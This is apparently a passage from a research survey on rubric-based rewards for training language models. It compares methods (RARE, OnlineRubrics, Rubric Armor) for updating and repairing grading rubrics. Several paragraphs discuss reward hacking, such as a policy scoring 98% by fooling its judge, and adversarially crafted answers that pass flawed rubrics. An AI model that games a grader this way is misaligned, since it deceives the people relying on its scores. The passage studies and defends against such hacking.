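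New criteria can also become saturated, with every rollout getting full marks. This happened to 207 (24.5%) of the 846 replacements that initially left room for improvement and were still in use in the next pass through the data. Once a saturated criterion is removed, policies are no longer penalized for breaking it, although they continued to meet most of the earlier requirements.

A more serious limitation is that full marks may only mean the policy has learned to fool the judge. Late in the ordinary medical run by Yang, Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's average reward on the training task was 98%, but on HealthBench-Hard it wrongly credited 40% of criteria, according to the stronger grader. If the policy earned full marks on a criterion by fooling the judge, RARE would treat that criterion as finished and could replace it, and Focal Reward would lower its weight. Tian and colleagues measured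 script quality but did not track a stronger grader's score against the training reward, so their results don't show whether RARE reduces reward hacking.

### Finding what the rubric leaves out

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, creates new criteria throughout training. It bases them on differences between the current policy's rollouts and those of a control, which can be the original model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of rollouts, removes duplicate criteria and adds about eight new ones to the original rubric.

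Part of the argument for this is mathematical. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and the rubric omits some of them, the error in the training gradient is at most a constant times the total weight of the omitted criteria. Adding them to the rubric lowers this upper limit, but an added criterion helps only if it reflects real quality and has a sensible weight.

With the previous policy as the control, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 46.4% with the human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%, and on Arena-Hard from 52.4% to 56.5%. With criteria drawn from single answers, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.1%, so comparing rollouts seems to help. But the AlpacaEval gain shrank from 8.6 points to 2.4 after adjusting for length. The method can also miss a fault that both rollouts share, and Rezaei and colleagues don't claim that it recovers all the true criteria.

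*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and fix gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a bad answer that passes every criterion. For example, if a rubric for a question about the capital of France only checks the name, the answer might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. A quality judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

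The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer in full. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists.

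Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 everyday prompts, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest alternative had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval (40.0% to 39.6%), but RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9% after adjusting for length. They fairly call this indirect evidence that the method reduces hacking, because they didn't track a stronger grader's score during training. Each rubric takes many model calls, and a mistaken quality judge can add a criterion that penalizes good answers. A policy in training may also find gaps that the attacking model missed.
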